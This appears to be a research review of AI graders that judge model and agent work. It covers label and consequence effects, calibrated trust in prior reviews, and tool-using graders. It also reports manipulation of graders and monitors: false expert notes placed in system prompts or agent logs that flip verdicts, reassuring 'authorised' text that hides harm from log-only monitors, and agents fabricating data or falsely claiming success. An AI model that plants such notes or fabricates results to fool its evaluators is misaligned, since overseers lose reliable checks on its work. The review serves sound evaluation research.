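The first condition is that the label doesn't affect the verdict, and the second is that it doesn't affect the explanation. Suppose a grader prefers a summary because it covers more of the source. Changing the summary's label doesn't change its coverage, so the grader should still give that reason. If the verdict stays the same but the reason changes to suit the new label, the original reason probably didn't determine the verdict. Giving the same reason both times is weaker evidence that the reason did determine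 the verdict, because a grader could repeat an invented reason.

Tapwal and colleagues applied the test to five small open models and 1,000 pairs of summaries. The same language model had written both summaries in each pair, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising method. Without labels, the graders split roughly evenly between the two. With labels, three of the five chose the summary labelled as the language model's every time. But when the labels were swapped, all five graders still chose the same summary in at least 750 of the 1,000 pairs, so attraction to the words "language model" can't explain the preference. When the two texts were identical, the graders declared a tie in at least 976 cases out of 1,000.

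The results for the explanations are also hard to interpret. The researchers compared explanations using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and reported a change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. On their formula, any value above 0.5 means that the two explanations point in opposite directions, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. Even for the most affected grader, the explanations matched the displayed label in only about 43% of cases, less than the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random. The test is good, but these results don't show that the graders fitted their reasons to the labels.

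A grader that writes out its reasoning before the verdict would provide stronger evidence. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested one, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, along with two other models. The graders judged 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. An added sentence described the consequences of their scores: retraining or shutdown for models that scored badly, or wide release for models that scored well. On borderline responses from one benchmark, the sentence about release lowered the share that DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of 4,560 of its reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences.

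That was the largest effect in the paper's main results, but on a second benchmark the same sentence made DeepSeek-R1 stricter with all four types of response. Gupta and colleagues report an average shift towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points, but their detailed results for the two benchmarks average between 0.3 and 2.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 also ran with some randomness, so part of its shift may be noise. A keyword search can also miss a paraphrase.

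### How much an earlier verdict should count

A review by someone who is usually right is evidence about the work, just as a test run is, so a grader that ignored every outside opinion would lose useful information. An evaluation of the grader should therefore check whether the weight it gives to a review matches the reviewer's reliability.

Suppose a grader has checked a summary against its source and puts the odds that it is accurate at 4 to 1. It then learns that an earlier reviewer rejected the summary. If the reviewer judges a share $r$ of both good and bad summaries correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the grader's, the rejection has a likelihood ratio of

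$$\frac{P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{accurate})}{P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{inaccurate})} = \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

| Reviewer's reliability | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance the summary is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 2/3 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 80% | 1/4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 1/19 | 0.21 to 1 | 17% |

The grader should ignore a reviewer who is guessing and become less confident after a rejection by one who is right 60% of the time. It should reverse its verdict only if the reviewer is more reliable than its own check, which is right 80% of the time. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) states that a report from a source with reliability $q$ can shift the log-odds by at most $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, however conclusive the reported fact would be. A review of an earlier draft should shift them less, because the author may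 have fixed the problem since.

By this standard, the experiment with the marketing messages is weaker evidence against GPT-4.1 than it first looks. GPT-4.1 on its own and the older classifier were each right on about 49% of the 441 messages, so it would have been reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the classifier's labels some weight. But the researchers showed it only wrong labels, which could cause harmful flips, from a right verdict to a wrong one, but not helpful flips towards a correct label. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would have done better or worse overall with the classifier's real labels.

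The previous scores in the main experiment were random, but the graders had no way to detect this. Someone who believed the scores were genuine might reasonably have marked the texts down a little. The lack of difference between a previous 1.0 and a previous 3.9 is more telling, because a near pass should count against a text much less than a very low score.

Different AI graders often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which one grader was confidently wrong. Three other graders, all language models, gave the same answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected if their errors had been independent.

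Shared errors make agreement much less informative. Suppose a grader and an earlier reviewer are each right 80% of the time, and both approve a summary. If their errors are independent, the reviewer's approval raises the odds that the summary is accurate from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. If the reviewer instead repeats 32 of every 36 mistakes the grader makes, it must also agree with about 97% of the grader's correct verdicts to be right 80% of the time overall. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.97/0.89, or about 1.1, and raises the odds to 4.4 to 1. Disagreement is as informative as before, because when two equally reliable graders disagree, each is equally likely to be right, whether or not they usually make the same mistakes.

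A grader can give a review the wrong weight because it misjudges how reliable the source is, or because it estimates the reliability correctly but fails to use the estimate. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) makes this distinction in its account of earlier work on trust in news sources. The experiments on authorship and dates don't separate the two causes, because the labels "human expert" and "1950" don't come with a stated accuracy.

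*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) removes the first problem by telling the model how accurate the source is. Versions of Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions after a hint from a source whose stated accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. With four options, a hint from a source with accuracy $r$ should shift the log-odds of the option it names by $\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$. The shift is zero at 25%, the accuracy of guessing, and negative below that, because a source that does worse than chance is evidence against the option it names. Both models moved towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or lower. The models weren't grading, but a grader with the same habit would mark work down after a bad review even if it knew the reviewer was guessing.

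## Graders that can open files and run code

A grader that lacks the evidence can sometimes fetch it. Developers give such graders tools for listing files, querying databases, running tests or opening web pages, and let them decide which to use before they reach a verdict. Researchers call the arrangement agent-as-a-judge. You and colleagues describe it as a loop. The grader keeps a record of the task, the work and its findings so far. At each step it uses the record to choose a check, carries out the check and adds the result to the record. If $r_n$ is the record after the last of $n$ checks, a final step $g$ turns it into the verdict:

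$$r_0 \to r_1 \to \cdots \to r_n, \qquad \hat{y} = g(r_n).$$

Brown and colleagues describe an example from a database migration. The task required the agent to add 200 customers with new ID numbers, an empty fax field and a particular support representative, using one bulk command. The grader counted the new rows, confirmed that the IDs ran from 60 to 259, checked the fax and representative fields in every row, and looked up several customers by email address. It then read the agent's log to see whether one command had added all the rows, which the finished database doesn't show. It passed the run after matching each requirement to a finding.

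### Why tools were expected to help

You et al. argue that a grader confined to the material it receives has to fall back on its priors whenever a decisive fact is missing. A grader that can use tools to look up the fact should depend less on its priors.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared graders with and without tools in *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark of 516 agent runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. DeepSeek with tools did better than Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score without them (75.1). GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on databases. More rounds of tool use improved DeepSeek's scores on every type of task tested. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either model.

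The absolute scores are less impressive. F1 doesn't count correct rejections of bad work, so a grader that passes everything scores about 67 when half the runs are successes. Shi and colleagues collected similar numbers of successes and failures for the file and database tasks. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67.5 on the file tasks and 67.3 on the database tasks, and DeepSeek scored just under 73 on both. These graders made many mistakes even though they could inspect the evidence and no one had yet tried to mislead them.

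### Graders that see only the agent's account

A grader without tools can give high marks to a claim it cannot check. Flynt (2026) reports such a case in *GroundEval*, which presents a program for checking what agents looked at. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked in a simulated company that kept its records in nine systems, including Slack and the document store Confluence. The agent was asked whether anyone had created a Confluence page involving an employee called Jamie on a certain date. It said no and described a different page by someone else. The page involving Jamie did exist, but the agent had never opened it.

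Kimi K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi even credited the agent with checking all the Confluence activity for that day. Flynt's program scored the answer 0 because it contradicted the simulation's record of events. The program scored the agent's search separately, at 0.273, by comparing the activity log with eleven items that a proper search should have covered.

The two graders had no evidence to inspect, because they received only the question and the agent's prose, while the program had the log and the correct answer. The graders might have done better with access to Confluence. The case also comes from the developer of the competing program. Flynt suggests that such failures are common, but the paper gives scores from language models for only this one of the experiment's 96 questions.

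Graders of phone-operating agents usually see more than prose, though they still can't fetch anything. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six grading methods, each with five models, on 931 runs in 59 Android apps. Accuracy against human labels ranged from 76% to 91%. A grader that passed every run would have scored 53%. For one simple method, the researchers varied what the grader saw.

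| Material shown | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | not reported | 83.8 |
| 3 screenshots | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| 3 screenshots and the agent's reasoning | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| 3 screenshots and lists of on-screen elements | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| 3 screenshots, reasoning and lists | 84.3 | 90.1 |
| 12 screenshots at 1/4 resolution | 86.7 | 90.3 |
| 48 screenshots at 1/16 resolution | 85.7 | 90.8 |
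| 192 screenshots at 1/64 resolution | 82.5 | 86.7 |

Giving graders 48 screenshots instead of only the final one raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 7 points and that of three other models by 2 to 6. Accuracy fell when graders were given 192 tiny screenshots. Adding the agent's reasoning did not reduce accuracy overall, although graders in the *OSReward* experiments tended to accept agents' incorrect claims of success. The people who labelled the phone runs had also read the agents' reasoning, so it could have influenced the labels as well as the graders.

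Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, most of these were successful runs that the graders had marked as failures. In one, the agent created the required folder and then moved to another screen, and the graders went by the last screenshot. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 were failed runs that the graders had passed. For example, an agent asked for the nearest car park opened a search result, and no grader checked whether it was the nearest. In another run, a note appeared in the editor with the right name and text, but the agent never saved it. A grader able to list the phone's files would have found that the note wasn't there.

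Logs can also have gaps that a grader doesn't report. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) tested two recent models on agent logs with some tool calls missing. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps, and it flagged 20 once the researchers restored them. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 22 faulty steps with the calls missing and 19 with them restored, but with the calls missing it also flagged 15 of 30 comparison steps. The gaps made Claude too lenient and GPT too suspicious, and neither model's responses identified the missing calls.

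### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues tested whether graders with tools stick to what they find. They used two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model graded about 980 agent runs from the database, file and web research parts of AJ-Bench; Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets command-line tasks; and SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. The benchmarks' own checks supplied the correct verdicts.

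Each grader judged a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The grader then judged the run three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. If the grader had passed the work, the note claimed that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently found some requirements unmet. If the grader had failed the work, the note claimed that the expert had found every requirement met. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong.

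| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48 | 26 | 77 | 48 |
| Files | 40 | 10 | 57 | 29 |
| Web research | 36 | 27 | 14 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 18 | 33 | 14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 37 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| All runs | 38 | 11 | 24 | 28 |

Brown and colleagues summarise the result as up to 40% of verdicts flipped, which roughly fits Opus 4.7's overall rate. Individual rates ranged from 3% to 77%, though the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. Opus was the most accurate grader without the note, at 76.3%, and also the easiest to mislead, while Sonnet was the hardest. Sonnet had produced the Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench runs, so a preference for its own work may have helped it resist claims that they had failed. But it also resisted claims that they had succeeded, and no note corrected any of its 37 wrong verdicts on Terminal-Bench.

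Some of these verdicts would have changed without any note, even with majority votes. With the expert's note, 26% of correct verdicts changed, compared with 8% when the note came from someone who admitted only skimming the work. Random variation probably accounts for no more than roughly that 8%.

True notes also led Opus to correct 65% of its wrong verdicts, GPT-OSS 42%, Qwen 46% and Sonnet 33%. Every grader followed a true note more often than a false one. The evidence may have kept them from following false notes, or they may have been less confident in their wrong verdicts to begin with.

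Counting both kinds of flip, Sonnet's accuracy barely changed, from 74.7% to 75.1%, while Opus's fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. These totals are a poor guide to the effect of real reviews, because each note contradicted the grader's first verdict and so was right only when the grader had been wrong, about a quarter of the time. A competent human reviewer would be right far more often and would frequently agree with the grader.

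Deferring to a more reliable reviewer can also be reasonable, so flip rates alone can't show whether a grader deferred sensibly or failed to use the evidence. Telling the two apart requires checking what the grader had already established when it changed its verdict.

### Wording, authority and direction

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 to mark which of seven or nine error categories applied to each failed run. They then showed it a note saying that the run contained all of them. The effect was the share of initially unmarked categories that the note led Sonnet to mark. If Sonnet marked two of seven categories on its own and six after reading the note, the effect would be four out of five, or 80%.

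| Feature varied | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | States that a reviewer flagged them and asks for a check | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Unnamed | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Another language model | 38% |
| Certainty | "definitely" | 62% |
| | "likely" | 41% |
| | "possibly" | 22% |

The order of the effects is mostly sensible, since a confident claim from an expert deserves more weight than a tentative one from a program, but their size is harder to defend. When told without evidence that a run contained every kind of error on the list, Sonnet marked most of the categories it had previously left blank. Nobody had established which errors the runs contained, so some of the additions may have been correct, but few failed runs are likely to contain all seven or nine kinds of error.

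The effect also depended on where the note appeared. The strongest note had an effect of 77% in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, 66% in a user message at the end, and 43% as a line in the agent's log. Repeating it 25 times through the log made no difference. Sonnet apparently gave more weight to statements that seemed to come from whoever was running the evaluation.

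On four of the five datasets, graders were easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work.

| Dataset | Correct passes turned into fails | Correct fails turned into passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

This is probably because a single unmet requirement is enough to fail a run. A grader inclined to agree with a negative note needs only one debatable detail to justify failing the run, but to agree with a positive note it must dismiss a specific defect it has already found. Brown and colleagues suggest that SWE-Bench is different because the agents had often left passing tests behind. Such tests make a claim of failure harder to believe and a claim of success easier.

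### How the verdicts went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips by comparing each grader's runs with and without the note. In the over-trust cases, the grader investigated about as well as before and reached the correct conclusion, but then changed its verdict to agree with the note. In the database migration, it confirmed all 200 rows but still deferred to the expert. In the loop, its record $r_n$ was sound and the error was in $g$, the step from record to verdict.

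In some cases of over-trust, the grader also judged the same fact more harshly when it had the note. One agent had to identify musical instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art and called one a huqin. The museum lists it as an erhu, which is a member of the huqin family. Without the note, the grader accepted the answer because of that relationship, but with the note it mentioned the same relationship and failed the run. This example is weaker than the migration example because one of the three runs without the note also ended in a fail.

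Some graders invented support for the note. In one task, an agent had to sort nine files into folders by size, and the grader found all nine in the right place. After reading that an expert had failed the work, the grader decided that the agent must have used a backup copy of the folder and that the real check would be run on a different one. Its own commands had already shown that the folder the agent used was the one under evaluation.

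Under-investigation is easiest to see in a run where the agent was supposed to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note stating that the work was complete, the grader made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and gave a score of 95. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but treated this as a minor concern.

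Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick classified each flip by majority vote after reading both runs, the note and the correct outcome. They attributed 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's to over-trust. The paper calls the Opus grader 4.6 in this analysis and 4.7 in most other places. The open-weight graders more often invented support or stopped early.

These percentages cover a different set of flips from those in the table of datasets. The researchers classified a subset of 197 agent runs and included questions such as overall quality, which have no independent answer key. For those questions, they counted a change of at least 10 points out of 100 as a flip. They also classified each repetition separately, so one agent run could contribute several flips.

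Using models to explain other models' errors raises the same doubts as using them to grade, especially since Opus helped classify its own flips and had the deciding vote when all three models disagreed. Brown and colleagues therefore had three people classify all 97 harmful flips on the pass-or-fail question without seeing the models' answers. The majority label was over-trust for 73% of the flips, under-investigation for 18% and invented support for 9%. The three models agreed with the people on 74% of the flips but chose invented support 26 times, compared with the people's 9. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the people only 34% of the time, about as often as guessing among three options would. The human labels strengthen the case for over-trust, at least on the pass-or-fail question.

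The notes sometimes led to better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed a film appeared on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the grader from opening the list. Without a note, the grader assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. With a note stating that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on it. The three models classified a third of the helpful flips as better investigation. In 29%, the grader had simply adopted a verdict that happened to be right, and in the rest it had reinterpreted evidence it already had.

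### More checking and more flips

Graders that took more turns didn't consistently resist the note better. They should have if graders changed their verdicts because they hadn't looked hard enough. The correlation between the number of turns and harmful flips was negative for the two open-weight models (−0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen), as that explanation predicts, but positive for the Claude models (+0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet). All four correlations are weak. The strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped.

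Hard cases could produce the positive correlations even if the extra checking does no harm. Suppose easy cases take 5 turns and flip 5% of the time, while hard cases take 15 turns and flip 30% of the time. Longer investigations would then have more flips even if an extra turn never changed a verdict. This explanation is more likely because Brown and colleagues pooled the five datasets here, which differ in both the work they require and their flip rates.

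The open-weight models showed the opposite pattern, which difficulty alone doesn't explain. They tended to stop early, which might explain it, since a grader that quits after finding one sign in favour of the note has a short run and a wrong verdict. The Claude models more often finished their checks and then had to reconcile the results with the note. In the migration, the grader had already called the database evidence clear when it recounted in light of the expert's claim. The extra turns in such a run result from the conflict and don't cause the flip.

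Each grader chose how many turns to take, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by setting different turn limits at random for the same cases and adding the note to all of them. Shi and colleagues varied the limit and found that more turns helped, but they didn't give their graders a misleading note.

### What graders open when they also have the agent's log

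Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, controlled for difficulty by having graders investigate the same runs under different conditions. The graders looked for harm an agent had done, such as stealing data or damaging files. One grader could inspect the computer but didn't receive the agent's log. Another had the same model, tools and reasoning budget, but also received the log.

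On 150 runs, a DeepSeek model averaged 24.1 tool calls without the log and 12.6 with it. Its calls that gathered evidence fell from 18.5 to 7.4. GPT-4.1, which graded about half of the runs, went from 25.7 calls to 14.9. The graders used their tools less when the log gave them an account of what had happened, even though their limit was no tighter.

Checking less isn't necessarily a mistake, because a log contains evidence and can help a grader decide where to look. The share of harmful runs that each arrangement caught gives a better idea of what graders miss when they check less.

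| Dataset | Log only | Computer only | Both, one grader | Two separate graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system tasks | 68% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Browser tasks | 23% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| OS-Harm | 67% | 64% | 69% | 77% |

The last column counts a run as caught if either the log-only or the computer-only grader reported harm. Setia and colleagues write that the grader with both sources missed more harm than the computer-only grader, but these figures show that only on the browser tasks, where the difference was one run out of 22. On the other two datasets, the grader with both sources caught slightly more, even though it made fewer checks on at least one of them. Together, the two separate graders caught the most harm or tied for the most, but on OS-Harm they raised false alarms on 15 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the log-only grader.

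Some harm was visible only in the log, and some only on the computer itself. A deleted file may leave no trace on the computer, but the log contains the command that removed it. In one case, an agent overwrote a user's payment card with a decoy, and the log recorded only that it had saved a card.

Setia and colleagues also tested whether reassuring language could mislead the graders. They changed the instructions in the log but kept the agent's commands and their results the same. When the instructions included a statement that the actions were authorised, the log-only grader caught the harm in 1 of 6 runs, down from 4 of 6. The graders that could inspect the computer, including the one that also read the log, caught it in all 6. Six runs of two tasks are too few to establish the effect. The reassurance was also inside the log, where the false note had influenced Sonnet less than it did in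 the system prompt.

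## Categories of diagnostic error in medicine and how they fit graders

Brown and colleagues sorted their graders' wrong verdicts into over-trust, under-investigation and invented support, as doctors have sorted missed diagnoses for decades. A doctor can miss a disease because no one ran the right test, because they stopped looking at the first plausible answer, or because they explained away a telling result. Medical researchers have named these failures and counted them in real patients, but they have long disagreed about whether the names explain anything.

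### The named errors

Many of the names for diagnostic errors come from psychology. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but lead to predictable mistakes called biases. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry applied this work to diagnosis in a long list of what he called cognitive dispositions to respond. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, put the number of biases in the general literature at over 100, and medical writers have described nearly 40 of them.

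The list is based on the dual-process theory of thinking, in which System 1 is fast, effortless pattern recognition and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning. In the simplest version of the theory, a diagnostic error begins when System 1 produces a wrong answer and persists because System 2 doesn't correct it.

Premature closure is accepting a conclusion before checking it sufficiently. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein, 2019) describes a patient who becomes short of breath after an operation. Surgery raises the risk of a blood clot in the lung, so the doctor diagnoses a clot and looks no further. The patient actually has fluid in the lungs, which a more detailed examination would have shown.

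Anchoring is staying too close to a first impression when later evidence counts against it. Hartigan and colleagues describe a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose leg is painful, warm and red, which fits a skin infection. Recent surgery, a period of immobility and oral contraceptives would all make a clot in a deep vein more likely. A doctor who learns of these and still considers only an infection has anchored. One who never asks about them shows premature closure, and one who orders only tests that could support a diagnosis of infection shows confirmation bias.

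Search satisficing means ending the search after one plausible finding, as when a doctor spots one fracture on a hand X-ray and doesn't look for a second. Availability bias means judging by whatever comes to mind easily. A doctor who recently missed a bleed around the brain may suspect one in later patients who show little sign of it.

Doctors also inherit each other's mistakes. In a framing effect, a ward doctor who receives a patient with a working diagnosis from the emergency department may interpret every new finding in light of that diagnosis. In diagnostic momentum, a diagnosis becomes harder to question as it passes from one clinician to the next. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* groups both as forms of inheriting someone else's thinking. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes a similar bias among radiologists,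 called satisfaction of report or alliterative bias, in which an earlier reading of a patient's scans influences the current one.

These categories overlap. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, researchers watched doctors treat simulated patients and found that anchoring and premature closure were among the three most frequent errors and were significantly associated with each other. The association is unsurprising, because someone who sticks to a first impression has less reason to keep looking.

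### A hundred missed diagnoses

A list of possible errors doesn't show which ones matter. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were injured, and 33 of them died. The researchers reviewed the records and interviewed the clinicians where they could.

They divided the causes into three kinds: "no-fault", system-related and cognitive. Seven cases involved only no-fault errors. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, or 5.9 per case. System problems, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of the cases, and cognitive problems to 74%. Since only 93 cases had either kind of problem, 46 must have had both.

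Cognitive factors include faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis, which means drawing the wrong conclusion from the information at hand. Faulty synthesis was the most common of these, while faulty knowledge was uncommon. The most common single cause was premature closure.

All 100 cases were errors, so the series can't show how often the same habits accompany correct diagnoses. If doctors settled on the first plausible diagnosis in 70% of all cases, about 70% of missed diagnoses would show this habit, called premature closure, even if it made errors no more likely. There were also nearly six factors per case, so the choice of a main cause depends heavily on the reviewer's judgment.

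Graber and colleagues' distinction between system errors and cognitive errors applies to graders better than most of the individual biases do. For example, a developer who gives a grader the agent's announcement but no access to the airline's database has made a system error.

### Search, recognition and decision

Researchers can study missed evidence more directly in radiology, because they can record where a radiologist looks. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and colleagues tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They divided the misses into three kinds of error. In a search error, the eyes never rest on the nodule. In a recognition error, they rest on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the clinician looks at it long enough to recognise it but doesn't report it, perhaps because it seems harmless.

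*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the cut-off as 600 milliseconds of looking within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. By that rule, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. So in roughly 70% of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule.

The proportions depend on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses on chest CT scans. Search errors almost disappeared when radiologists looked for growths in a simulated flight through the colon. The line between recognition and decision errors is also uncertain, because a single time limit separates them even though some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

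A grader's tool log resembles an eye tracker in that it shows which files the grader opened, but not which lines affected the verdict. Written findings are more informative than gaze time because they can show what the grader recognised. The grader that confirmed all 200 rows of migrated data and then failed the run had recognised the evidence, so its mistake was a decision error. When a grader receives a picture or a long transcript in its prompt and returns only a score, researchers have no equivalent of the eye tracker, so they have to alter the evidence and see whether the score changes.

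### The categories applied to graders

The table matches each clinical category, where possible, to one of the three situations from the flight-booking example: the evidence was not supplied, not inspected, or overridden.

| Clinical name | What it looks like in a grader | Observation that would show it | Situation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing test result | The grader gets only the agent's account of its work | The verdict changes once the grader receives the file | Not supplied | Good |
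| Premature closure | It gives a verdict with a decisive check still open | The log contains no query of the file that settles the case | Not inspected | Good, if there is a log |
| Confirmation bias | It runs only checks that could support its first view | Its queries change when researchers change the first view | Not inspected | Fair |
| Search satisficing | It stops after one defect or one sign of success | It reports a planted defect less often when a second, more obvious one is present | Usually not inspected | Fair |
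| Recognition error | It opens the file but misses the fault | The log shows the file, and the grader's notes don't mention the fault | Between not inspected and overridden | Fair |
| Anchoring | It stays too close to an earlier score | Random earlier scores pull its own score towards them | Overridden | Good |
| Framing | Its verdict follows the description of the work | The same work gets different verdicts under two descriptions | Overridden | Good |
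| Diagnostic momentum | It adopts an earlier verdict against its own findings | The log contains a correct finding that the verdict contradicts | Overridden | Good |
| Faulty knowledge | It can't interpret the evidence | It also fails when asked directly about the evidence | None of the three | Good |
| Availability bias | It judges by recent cases | Its verdicts change with the example cases in its prompt | Overridden | Poor |
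| Fatigue | No real counterpart | None | None of the three | Poor |

Search satisficing, which means ending a search once something is found, is only sometimes an error for a grader. A grader that only has to pass or fail a run can stop at the first definite defect. Stopping early is an error when the grader has to list every defect, or when it stops at the first sign of success.

Availability bias depends on memory, such as a doctor's memory of last week's patients, and a grader usually starts each case with no memory of the previous one. The closest counterpart is a grader with example verdicts in its prompt. Availability bias should work in both directions, but in the experiment with skewed examples, only the acceptances had much effect.

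Fatigue is an even worse fit for graders. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. A model doesn't tire over the course of a day. It may do worse as its prompt grows longer, which can look like fatigue, but rest wouldn't help, and a developer can fix the problem by starting a new conversation. Categories that involve a doctor's feelings, such as over-reporting for fear of missing something, also have no obvious counterpart in graders, though training that heavily punishes missed defects could produce the same behaviour.

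Some grader errors don't fit any category on these lists well. A grader that prefers the more detailed answer hasn't failed to look for alternatives, since it has both answers in front of it. The nearest clinical comparison might be a doctor who trusts a referral letter more because it is longer, but none of Croskerry's best-known categories describes that.

### Labels that depend on the outcome

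Most counts of cognitive error come from people who review a case after learning that the diagnosis was wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much knowing the outcome affects which biases reviewers identify. They gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases, and asked which biases were present. The stated outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

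The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They agreed on which biases were present hardly more often than chance would produce, with Cohen's kappa for the individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044. The participants belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were not novices.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, which surveyed acute-care physicians, also concluded that knowing the outcome affects how physicians judge a colleague's decisions. If reviewers find twice as many biases in a case because it ended badly, then finding many biases in cases of error is weak evidence that bias caused the errors.

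Part of the disagreement may come from the material. Zwaan and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous cases, and written case summaries show what a doctor did but little of what the doctor was thinking. Surry, Torre and colleagues (2018), in *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors*, instead had people think aloud while answering multiple-choice questions about patients. The coders, who mostly didn't know whether an answer was right, agreed on the biases and found that these were associated with wrong answers. This is the best reply to the charge of hindsight bias, although exam questions, unlike real patients, present all the facts at once.

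Even without hindsight, the method of observation affects the count. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* recorded students thinking aloud during a simulation, asked them afterwards what they had been thinking, and observed what they did. Premature closure appeared 9, 6 and 9 times respectively. Search satisficing appeared 4 times in the think-aloud record and never in the other two. Omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, appeared 5 times in the observations and never in the think-aloud record.

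The same doubts apply to labels for graders' errors. The people who classified Brown and colleagues' 97 harmful flips presumably knew that all of those verdicts were wrong. Unlike a clinical reviewer, they also had a matching run by the same grader on the same work without the misleading note. That comparison is good evidence that the note mattered, but weaker evidence of whether a particular flip was over-trust or invented support.

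### Bias or missing knowledge

Another objection is that many supposed biases are gaps in knowledge. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, gives knowledge the central role in diagnostic skill. On this view, the doctor who diagnosed a clot in the lung may have stopped there because no other explanation came to mind. A reviewer would record premature closure, but telling the doctor to keep an open mind wouldn't have given them another explanation to consider. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* similarly raises the possibility that a lack of diagnostic skill can underlie premature closure.

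Royce and colleagues reply with figures from more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts. Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of the cases, and reviewers, who knew how each case had ended, found a lapse in clinical reasoning in 73% of those. They attributed only 3% of all the cases to a lack of knowledge, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 73%. If all of the 3% were diagnostic cases, lack of knowledge would account for 15% of diagnostic errors, and lapses in reasoning would outnumber knowledge gaps by about 5 to 1, not 24 to 1.

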